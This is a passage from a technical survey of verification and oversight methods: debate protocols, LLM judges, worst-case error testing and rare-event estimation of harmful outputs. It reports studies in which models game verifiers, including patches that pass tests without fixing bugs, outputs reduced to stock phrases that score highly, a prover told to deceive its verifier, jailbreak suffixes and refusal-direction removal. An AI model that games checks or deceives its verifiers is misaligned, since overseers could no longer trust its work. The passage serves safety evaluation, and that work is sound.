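The proof treats the evidence value like a gambler's money. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything in each round. With a probability of at most 51%, the stake is divided by 0.51, and otherwise the gambler loses it all, so on average the gambler has no more money after a round than before it. If the chance of ever reaching £20 were above 5%, a gambler who stopped on reaching £20 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument.

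The rounds need not be independent. The bound p has to hold in each round given everything that has happened so far, so the reviewer can choose the next question based on earlier answers. The reviewer can also keep checking without losing the error guarantee, because the theorem covers every moment at which the value might reach the threshold. An ordinary statistical test loses its guarantee if the investigator keeps collecting data until the result looks convincing.

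The guarantee covers one review of one claim, so the risk still accumulates if the model revises a rejected answer and a new review begins.

### Where the bounds come from

The theorem assumes values for q and c, which anyone applying it must justify. The guarantee for true claims also requires a third number, a, the lowest probability that an honest model answers a question adequately. A true claim then passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

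The structure of the task can supply q. Suppose the claim is that AB = C for matrices A, B and C. In Freivalds' check, the reviewer draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C has a wrong entry in its seventh column, changing only the seventh entry of t changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of that entry's two values. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most one half, regardless of the model's output.

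The conference schedule is much harder to check this way. In the paper's example, ten sessions give 100 requirements, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. A faulty schedule may violate only one requirement, so a random check may have only a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, 332 checks have to pass before the evidence value reaches 20. The guarantee that a correct schedule will be accepted practically disappears, because one misread check can be enough to reject it. It would be easier to check all 100 requirements once.

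The organiser may prefer to follow up on whatever looks suspicious in the conversation. The theorem still holds if a fixed share of the checks remains random, but the other checks don't count towards its guarantee. If one check in five is random, the required number of passes rises to 1,663.

The bound c is the hardest to justify. It must hold after every possible conversation and against every prover, including one that lays out accurate details confusingly. Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not evidence for such a bound, and that nobody has tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of these steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

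### Five checks or ten

Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time, the reviewer misreads at most 2% of results, and an honest model always answers adequately. The probabilities of accepting a false claim and of rejecting a true one then depend on how many checks must pass.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
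| 7 | 0.9% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. With a misreading rate of 2%, a reviewer who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones needs exactly five checks. If the limit on false claims is 1%, no number of checks meets both targets. Reducing the misreading rate to 1.4% would make seven checks sufficient, so a clearer display of the records may help more than a longer review. A longer review could even increase misreadings, because the reviewer would have less time and attention for each check.

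The conflict arises largely because the reviewer rejects a claim after a single failed check. If the reviewer instead ran 20 checks and accepted when at least 17 passed, then under the same bounds they would accept a false claim with probability at most 0.2% and a true one with probability at least 99.9%. This requires more rounds, and the reviewer would have to stay equally careful throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also compare five of Freivalds' checks with multiplying the matrices directly, which would always give the right verdict if the reviewer made no mistakes. Under their assumptions, the reviewer multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time, so direct multiplication may accept up to 6.2% of wrong products, compared with 3.3% for the five checks. But when they halve the assumed mental effort of direct multiplication, that upper limit falls to 3.4%, and the method accepts at least 96.6%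 of correct products, compared with 91.1% for the five checks. The effort figures are illustrative, so the comparison does not show which method would work better for real people.

### Slips and blind spots

The figures in the table are based on a misreading chance of at most 2% on every check. Suppose instead that the reviewer misreads 2% of ordinary results because they always misread one table format. A prover with a false claim can put every reply into that format, and the claim will pass ten checks as easily as one. Repetition does not help here, just as it does not help with a verifier that is always wrong on the same inputs.

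Egashira and colleagues call errors "systematic" when they depend on the question and the answer, which means a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers beginning with a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors that the first one misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If the models had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. It was right 90.9% of the time, and on 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and the experiment deliberately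 included many items on which people disagreed.

A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

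People have systematic weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier data that had seemed to favour simple methods of human oversight. They concluded that the evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

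### Debates that tolerate some human error

When a debate ends with a question to a person, a wrong answer can decide the debate even if both debaters argue perfectly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates a limited number of such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, but that nobody knows in advance which ones.

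Besides attacking Alice's claim, Bob may choose questions that make up at most a share ε of the distribution and replace people's answers to them with any he likes. An honest Bob can use this power to correct human errors that would let a false claim win, while a dishonest Bob can use it against a true claim by falsifying the answers that matter most to Alice. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win only with an argument that survives errors in any set of questions of this size. Chen and colleagues require similar robustness in their single-prover protocols, but they count errors among the answers used in the computation, while Irving counts them over a whole distribution of questions.

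The result depends heavily on that distribution. If it consists of questions that people ordinarily answer, there may be evidence of how accurately people answer them. But trained debaters may ask questions so unusual that they all fall within the 1% that people get wrong, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would not make the debate safe. If the distribution instead consists of the questions that trained debaters actually ask, developers can observe these questions but still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

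Bob's set of questions would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, for each question that comes up, whether Bob may replace the answer. The judge restores the copy after every query, as in the rewinding protocol, and tests it on sample questions to check that it stays within the limit. However, the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

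In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that one could sometimes compare people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". This second method sets ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than how often people are wrong, so the assumption behind the guarantee might be false.

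Dai also doubted that many useful arguments would be robust enough. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any program eventually stops. If the debate concerns one program, the relevant questions are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can falsify the answers to all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Avoiding this would require a distribution concentrated on questions relevant to the debate, which makes it harder to know how accurate people are on it.

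Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that one number is too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a particular direction. Irving's protocol allows errors in any pattern, but only up to a rate of ε, and a debater who can manipulate the judge may push the error rate above that limit.

Irving also points out that systematic bias can make the result unsafe even if people examine every branch of an argument instead of using debate to save time. His example is AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation would concentrate the errors in such research among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

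### Language models questioning each other

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc introduced Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a looser version of their protocol, in *Trust but Verify* (May 2026) and tested it with language models in both roles. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim that seems weakest. The prover may change its answer when challenged, and the exchange usually lasts up to 12 rounds. The researchers treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

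*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. The table shows results reported there and results calculated from the paper's counts. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
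|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

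On GPQA, acceptance was a useful sign of a correct answer for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini pair's 97.3% mostly reflects a strong prover, which gave only eight wrong first answers. The verifier accepted three of them. On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so its approval did not help identify correct answers, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess.

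The figures also vary between runs. In another result for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, the verifier accepted 77% of answers, and 84.2% of those were right. A simpler method did at least as well. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of these answers were right. The two methods did not always catch the same errors, so combining them might help.

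For the September paper, the researchers also told Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

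Haiku accepted a larger share of wrong answers when Sonnet was sincerely mistaken, 7 of 47 (14.9%), than when the prover was deceptive. The numbers are small, but the difference may arise because the deceptive prover defended wrong answers to every question, including easy ones, whereas sincere mistakes tend to occur on questions that are hard for both models. A test of deliberate deception can therefore give a lower error rate than ordinary use if it includes many claims that are easy to refute.

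None of these rates is an estimate of the soundness error, because they are averages over questions and the deception tests cover only two sets of instructions for one prover, which had no opportunity to search for arguments that fool Haiku. The verifier runs no checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and it can accept an answer without challenging it. The method also assumes an honest prover, as *Trust but Verify* acknowledges. Since the researchers ran each question only once per deception test, the 18 acceptances could come from 18 questions on which Haiku is always fooled, or from a 9% chance of error on every question.

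## Measuring worst-case error with repeated rollouts and adversarial provers

Repeating each question would distinguish these two explanations by showing whether the errors are tied to particular questions, which average accuracy cannot show. If Haiku has a 9% chance of error on every question, it should get only one or two wrong when it reruns the 18 questions that fooled it. If those questions always fool it, it will get all 18 wrong again.

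### Ten wrong verdicts in a row

In the code-validation experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day measured the share of test cases that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. If the runs are independent, a case with loss ℓ(x) produces ten wrong verdicts with probability ℓ(x)¹⁰, so the measure estimates

mean of ℓ(x)¹⁰ over the test distribution

The tenth power makes the measure blind to all but near-certain errors.

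| Loss on the case | Chance of ten wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | One in ten billion |

A case is more likely than not to count only if its loss exceeds 93%. A verifier that decided 1,000 cases by tossing a coin would have a 38% chance of a perfect score of zero. A far better verifier, always right on 99% of cases and always wrong on the rest, would score about 1% and look worse. The measure therefore needs to appear beside mean accuracy, as it does in Hammond and Adam-Day's results.

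The mean of ℓ(x)¹⁰ gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss with the same provers. If the mean is 1%, then ℓ(x)¹⁰ must be at least 1% for some input, because a mean cannot exceed a maximum, and the loss on that input must be at least 63%. The mean gives no matching upper bound, because inputs that the test distribution rarely or never produces could have any loss.

The same rollouts could also be used to estimate how often a second run on an input errs when the first run did, which is the mean of ℓ(x)² divided by the mean of ℓ(x). This rate is 5% for a verifier that errs 5% of the time on every input, and 100% for one that is always wrong on 1% of inputs and always right on the rest. Two runs per input are enough to estimate it, and it also picks up errors that recur only half the time.

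Repeated rollouts can still miss a weakness if the prover's messages vary. Suppose one in ten of its arguments for a false claim always fools the verifier and the others never do. The loss on that claim is 10%, and ten wrong verdicts in a row will almost never occur. But a prover that learns which argument works will succeed every time. A tester can detect this weakness by saving each argument and rerunning only the verifier on it.

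### Why the highest observed error rate misleads

Reporting the highest error rate seen on any input may seem a more direct way to measure the worst case, but it errs in the other direction. Suppose that a verifier has a loss of exactly 10% on each of 1,000 inputs. Any given input shows five or more errors in ten runs with probability 0.16%, so the chance that at least one of the thousand does is

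1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

The tester would probably report a worst case of 50% or more when the true figure is 10%. Testing more inputs makes this overestimate worse. With 10,000 such inputs, there is a 77% chance that at least one shows six or more errors.

The remedy is to use the original runs only to choose inputs, then estimate their losses from fresh rollouts. In this example, about 13 inputs would have four or more errors. Running each of them another 100 times would take 1,300 rollouts, compared with 10,000 for the original test. In those 100 runs, an input with a loss of 10% would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing more than 20 errors, while one with a loss of 50% would produce about 50. The screening can still miss bad inputs. An input with a loss of 50% has at least four errors in the original ten runs 83% of the time, and one with a loss of 30% only 35% of the time.

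If fresh rollouts take too much compute, the tester can correct the confidence bounds for the number of inputs. For a single input chosen in advance, five errors in ten runs would show with 95% confidence that the loss is above 22%. But among 1,000 inputs, some will have five errors by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a wrong bound by 1,000, which lowers the bound from 22% to about 4.8%, below the true loss of 10%.

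Upper bounds need many more runs. If an input has loss p, the chance of seeing no errors in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. Zero errors in 300 runs therefore bound the loss at about 1% with 95% confidence, while zero errors in ten runs bound it at only 26%. For the bound to hold for all 1,000 inputs at once, the 3 in 3/n must be raised to 9.9. Even if all 10,000 rollouts were right, that bound would be 63%. Lowering it to 1% would take 986 error-free runs on every input, or nearly a million in total.

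The same rule applies to the choice of inputs. If a tester draws 1,000 random inputs and finds none that the verifier always gets wrong, such inputs make up less than about 0.3% of the distribution, with 95% confidence. Running each input a thousand times instead of ten would not improve this bound, because the bound depends on how many different inputs the tester tried.

### Training a new prover against a frozen verifier

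All these bounds assume a fixed prover. To test the verifier against other provers, a tester can freeze the verifier and train a prover to get false claims accepted. The tester must know independently of the verifier which claims are true, and should take the final measurement on claims and rollouts that were not used in training.

Anil and colleagues attacked their frozen verifiers in two ways. They retrained the prover, which had to learn a strategy for many inputs, and they optimised the message for each input separately. They gave the attacker extra resources because they wanted the protocol to withstand provers more capable than the one in training.

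The verifier trained with a cooperative prover failed completely against both attacks. But it accepted every true claim, so it would have scored perfectly in a test with honest provers.

More recent attacks have used language models and real software tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which a program passes if it satisfies a fixed test suite. The attacker, a language model, received the problem, some of the tests and part of the reference solution, then proposed up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. One patch set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the tests.

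An attack succeeded if its patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 57.8%. Together, the three runs succeeded on 35 different tasks, six more than the best single run. Rajan concludes that the rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. However, a difference from the reference may not be an error. On average, the difference appeared on an input described in the original problem for only 21.8% of tasks.

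Checking patches against the reference solution also prevented false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of that solution, 28 of its 91 patches that passed the tests were the correct fix. A tester who counted every passing patch as an attack would have wrongly included those 28.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares a frozen learned verifier with a sound one under the same attack, a search that proposed 16 changes to a program at each step and kept the one with the highest verifier score. Against the sound verifier, 250 steps raised the true quality of the programs to 0.869. Against the learned verifier, the search reached its highest score within about 15 steps, and true quality stayed at 0.178. Correcting the learned verifier after each round raised true quality to 0.297.

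Testers can also reuse weaknesses that appeared in ordinary training. After their model learned to submit empty symbols and gibberish, Huang, Zeng and colleagues added other patterns, such as misleading opening phrases, and tried them on a range of verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that such simple patterns succeeded in up to 77.9% of cases against verifiers that write out their reasoning, but that verifiers that give only a verdict resisted them. These tests are easy to run, but they cover only the patterns that testers include.

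### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because the verifier is sound or because the attack is weak. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which are learned verifiers that score each step of a solution. They searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of faulty mathematical solutions. For one small verifier, these tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight others.

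The same search failed completely against another verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and lowered the scores it gave. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against this verifier, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This verifier scored a solution by its worst step, and the token search had left the faulty steps in place. The trained model avoided the penalty for faulty steps by leaving out the mathematics.

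Small technical details can also make an attack fail. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add text to a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Earlier attacks sometimes split this text into tokens differently during the search than the model did in use. Correcting the mismatch lowered the measured robustness of most non-random defences by more than 30%, to almost zero. Against defences that randomly alter the request, the improved attack still failed 62% to 88% of the time. The researchers regard these figures as far too optimistic, because the randomness disrupts the search for weaknesses without removing them.

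Whether a search finds a weakness also depends on its length and on chance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. A 50-step search would have found none of the eight. Results can also vary between runs. The judge that accepted empty answers caused a collapse in only half of the training runs, so a tester who did a single run would have had a 50% chance of missing the problem.

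Planting known weaknesses tests the search itself. If the search finds most of them, its failure to find others is better evidence that no others exist, though only for weaknesses of a similar kind. Rajan's audit found a kind of weakness that its attacks had missed. An AI attacker passed none of 61 science tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench-Science. If these were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the share of tasks that this attacker could exploit below about 5%. But when Rajan altered the outputs of the reference solutions, some of the altered outputs revealed loose grading.

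### Lower bounds, estimates and upper bounds

These tests and the proofs of earlier sections support different conclusions about the worst-case loss.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that someone has found | A lower bound | A false argument that passes 50 of 100 fresh runs shows with 95% confidence that the worst-case loss is at least 41% |
| Random sampling | An estimate for the stated inputs and provers | The 18 wrong answers accepted in 198 runs in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggest an average rate between 6% and 14% for similar questions and the same prover |
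| A proof or certificate | An upper bound for every member of a stated class | Guan and colleagues prove that no prover the verifier can rewind gets a false output accepted with probability above one third in a single run of their protocol |

For a single round of the graph protocol, the lower and upper bounds on worst-case error are both one half, because a prover that guesses does as well as the proof allows. For most learned verifiers, attacks provide a lower bound, but the only known upper bound is 100%.

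A sampling estimate can become badly wrong when the prover changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. Technical failures can also make a verifier look more reliable than it is. In the deception tests in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, four runs ended because the software could not read the prover's messages, and the researchers counted them as rejections. A prover that formatted its messages correctly might have won some of those runs.

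Some statistical methods offer guarantees but should still be grouped with sampling. The same paper describes systems that use labelled examples to set the score an AI system's answer must reach to be released. These systems can limit the rate of certain errors, but only if the examples represent the cases that arise in use. The paper's own bound comes from the structure of the task and doesn't require such examples.

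The simplest certificate comes from checking every input, which is possible when there are few enough. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the task was to explain the decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, so the researchers could compare the full rules with an outdated copy on every combination. A copy that lacked one important rule gave the wrong decision on 10.11% of them. This figure has no sampling error, and the comparison also finds every combination the copy gets wrong.

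### Certificates from random masking

Randomized smoothing can certify a verdict for all texts that differ from a given one by a limited amount, without checking each of them. Chen, Dong and colleagues apply it to a detector that flags harmful requests.

1. Make many copies of the request, hiding each token in each copy with probability β.
2. Run the detector on every copy. Let g be the share of copies it flags.
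3. Block the request if g reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful request. With probability βᵈ, the random masking hides all d of them, and the copy then looks exactly like one made from the original request. The detector's verdicts on such copies cannot change. In the worst case, the detector flagged all the other copies before the attack and flags none of them afterwards. So

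g after the attack ≥ g before the attack − (1 − βᵈ)

The bound holds for any detector, whatever the attacker writes. If the masking hides 90% of tokens, a detector that originally flags every copy must still flag at least 73% of them after any three tokens change. But a detector that sees only a tenth of a request may have too little information to recognise harm.

With 10% masking, the detector sees most of the request, but only 1% of copies hide both of two changed tokens. To certify against two changed tokens, the system must therefore block a request when the detector flags as few as 1% of its copies. This is practical only if the detector almost never flags harmless text. Chen, Dong and colleagues used a prompt that produced no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

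The value of g before the attack is estimated from random copies. If the detector flags all of 300 copies, the 3/n rule shows only that g is at least 99%. The possible 1% shortfall equals the certificate's entire margin, so the certificate cannot guarantee that any copies will still be flagged after the attack. If the detector flags all of 3,000 copies, the certificate guarantees that at least 0.9% will still be flagged. The copies sample the defender's own random masks, which the attacker cannot influence, rather than possible attacks.

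With GPT-4o as the detector and 10% masking, certificates covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens. The researchers estimated the highest possible average at 2.12, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, as when "bomb" becomes "cake" in a request for instructions, and the verdict should then change. For attacks that only add text at the end, certificates for Llama-3-8B with 25% masking covered an average of 6.57 added tokens, while practical attacks often add about 20.

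These averages are over a set of harmful requests, and each new request needs its own certificate. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, and the verdict may be wrong. Stability can even be harmful in a verifier of programs, because a verifier certified to give the same verdict after any seven edits must misjudge either a correct program or a copy with one of Hammond and Adam-Day's seven-edit bugs. A prover that writes a completely new argument also changes far more tokens than any of these certificates cover.

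## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Most learned verifiers have no certificate, so testers have to estimate their error rates from samples, and rare errors make this expensive. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the failure rate observed in n independent runs has a typical relative error of about

1 / √(np)

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 will fail. For a probability of one in a billion, it takes about a hundred billion runs. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a test of ten thousand runs will show no failures 37% of the time, and the 3/n rule will then give a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 in 10,000. A system with that failure probability that answers a billion questions a day will fail about 100,000 times a day.

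Several recent methods need far fewer runs. Researchers developed them to measure harmful or unusual outputs of language models, not errors by verifiers.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent, then corrects for having done so. The tester samples outputs from an altered model, called the proposal, and estimates the original model's failure probability as

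(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x, q(x) is the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight. If the proposal can produce every failure the original model can, the estimates average out to the true failure probability over many repetitions.

Suppose the original model has two harmful answers to a request, A and B, and gives one or the other once in 10,000 runs. The table compares two proposals.

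| | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 samples are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Its typical relative error is 10%. Plain sampling needs a million runs to reach the same error.

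The poor proposal also fails half the time, but it almost never gives answer B, which accounts for most of the original model's failures. B has a 99.5% chance of never appearing in 500 samples, and the estimate is then about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true value. If B appears once, the estimate is about 160 times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but nearly every tester would get a figure that is far too low.

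This cannot be detected from the samples, because all the failures in them have the same weight, as they would with a good proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cautions that one cannot tell from the observed weights whether a proposal covers the failures the sample missed.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this kind of problem for language models as low probability estimation, aiming to improve worst-case performance. They gave small models random inputs and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion inputs, lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

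Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely, was the most accurate method. But if the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is usually zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need to find a failing input. It splits the model's internal activations on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so n inputs give n² combinations. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

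### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

A model can also fail on a fixed input because it samples its words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it complied at least once with 74% of them within 10,000 samples. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% under greedy decoding, but with 63.9% under repeated sampling.

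To build a proposal distribution, the researchers compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave them a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it made the model more likely to comply. Removing more of it produces more failures but also makes the answers less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose how much to remove. They could also blend in the original model's probabilities, which ensures that the proposal can produce everything the original can.

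The resulting estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the plain estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 samples, which at that probability contain one failure on average. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison much weaker for the rarest failures. A language model also decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes affect both sets of estimates.

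Small changes to a request's wording could greatly change the risk. The researchers had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. When the researchers checked with plain sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk.

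### Training the proposal

To tune their proposal, Angell and colleagues need some examples of failure, which may be unavailable when failures are extremely rare. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published iterative unalignment, which trains the proposal without such examples.

1. Sample outputs from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the original model.
2. Adjust its parameters to raise a signal that makes failure more likely. If failure means producing a certain word, the signal can be the average log-probability that the model gives to that word at each step, which is available even when the word never appears.
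3. In the same adjustment, penalise departures from the original model's probabilities. The penalty grows when the weights of the sampled outputs become too uneven.
4. After 300 rounds, freeze the proposal and draw new samples for the estimate.

The researchers tested this on 319 events, using the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared in a short text. These events provide little information about safety, but the researchers could calculate their probabilities accurately from the models' next-token probabilities, even for tokens that almost never appeared.

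For ten events in 50-token texts, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method still used about 950 times less computing time. A factor of ten is a much looser standard than the 10% error discussed above, but it may be enough to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

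Events that required three words in any order were harder to estimate, and the method cut computing time by a factor of about eleven at most. For the most common of these events, which occurred in 0.66% of texts, training raised the method's computing time to about 146 times that of plain sampling. The training signal must also favour every important way the failure can happen. If it leaves one out, the penalty cannot restore it, and the estimate will probably be too low.

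### Copying promising partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal distribution. It samples every word from the original model, pausing at intervals to choose which partial outputs to continue.

Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method draws 50 copies from those two and 50 from the other 98, then continues all the copies. Each group keeps its total weight, so each copy in the first group gets 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each in the second gets 0.98/50, or 0.0196. If five copies in the first group turn out to be harmful and none in the second do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

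The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the partial answers, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that a harmfulness score gives little information about the first few words of an answer, so they first grouped answers by the model's internal activations and switched to the score later.

One test estimated how often a small model would continue a children's story with toxic text. About a million plain samples contained only 13 toxic stories, giving an estimated probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 repetitions with 14,336 samples each, one version of the weighted ensemble gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000. But the standard deviation of single estimates was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. This version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity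 score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, and so was Angell and colleagues' method, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000, compared with about 2.9 in 100,000 for plain sampling.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. On another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures more than six times as common, and recalculated the estimates from the same samples. The estimates from ensembles guided by internal activations were within about 2% of the reference value. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its proposal, which favoured the original kind of failure, rarely produced the newly included kind.

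### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

A common way to compare these methods is by the squared relative error of their estimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times the true value has an error of 81. A method that always estimates zero would therefore score better than one that always overestimates tenfold, even though an estimate of zero gives false reassurance. Yang and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors in orders of magnitude and treating an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

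In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a rule that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero and lets the user decide how much worse underestimates are. For a true probability p and an estimate g, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = g

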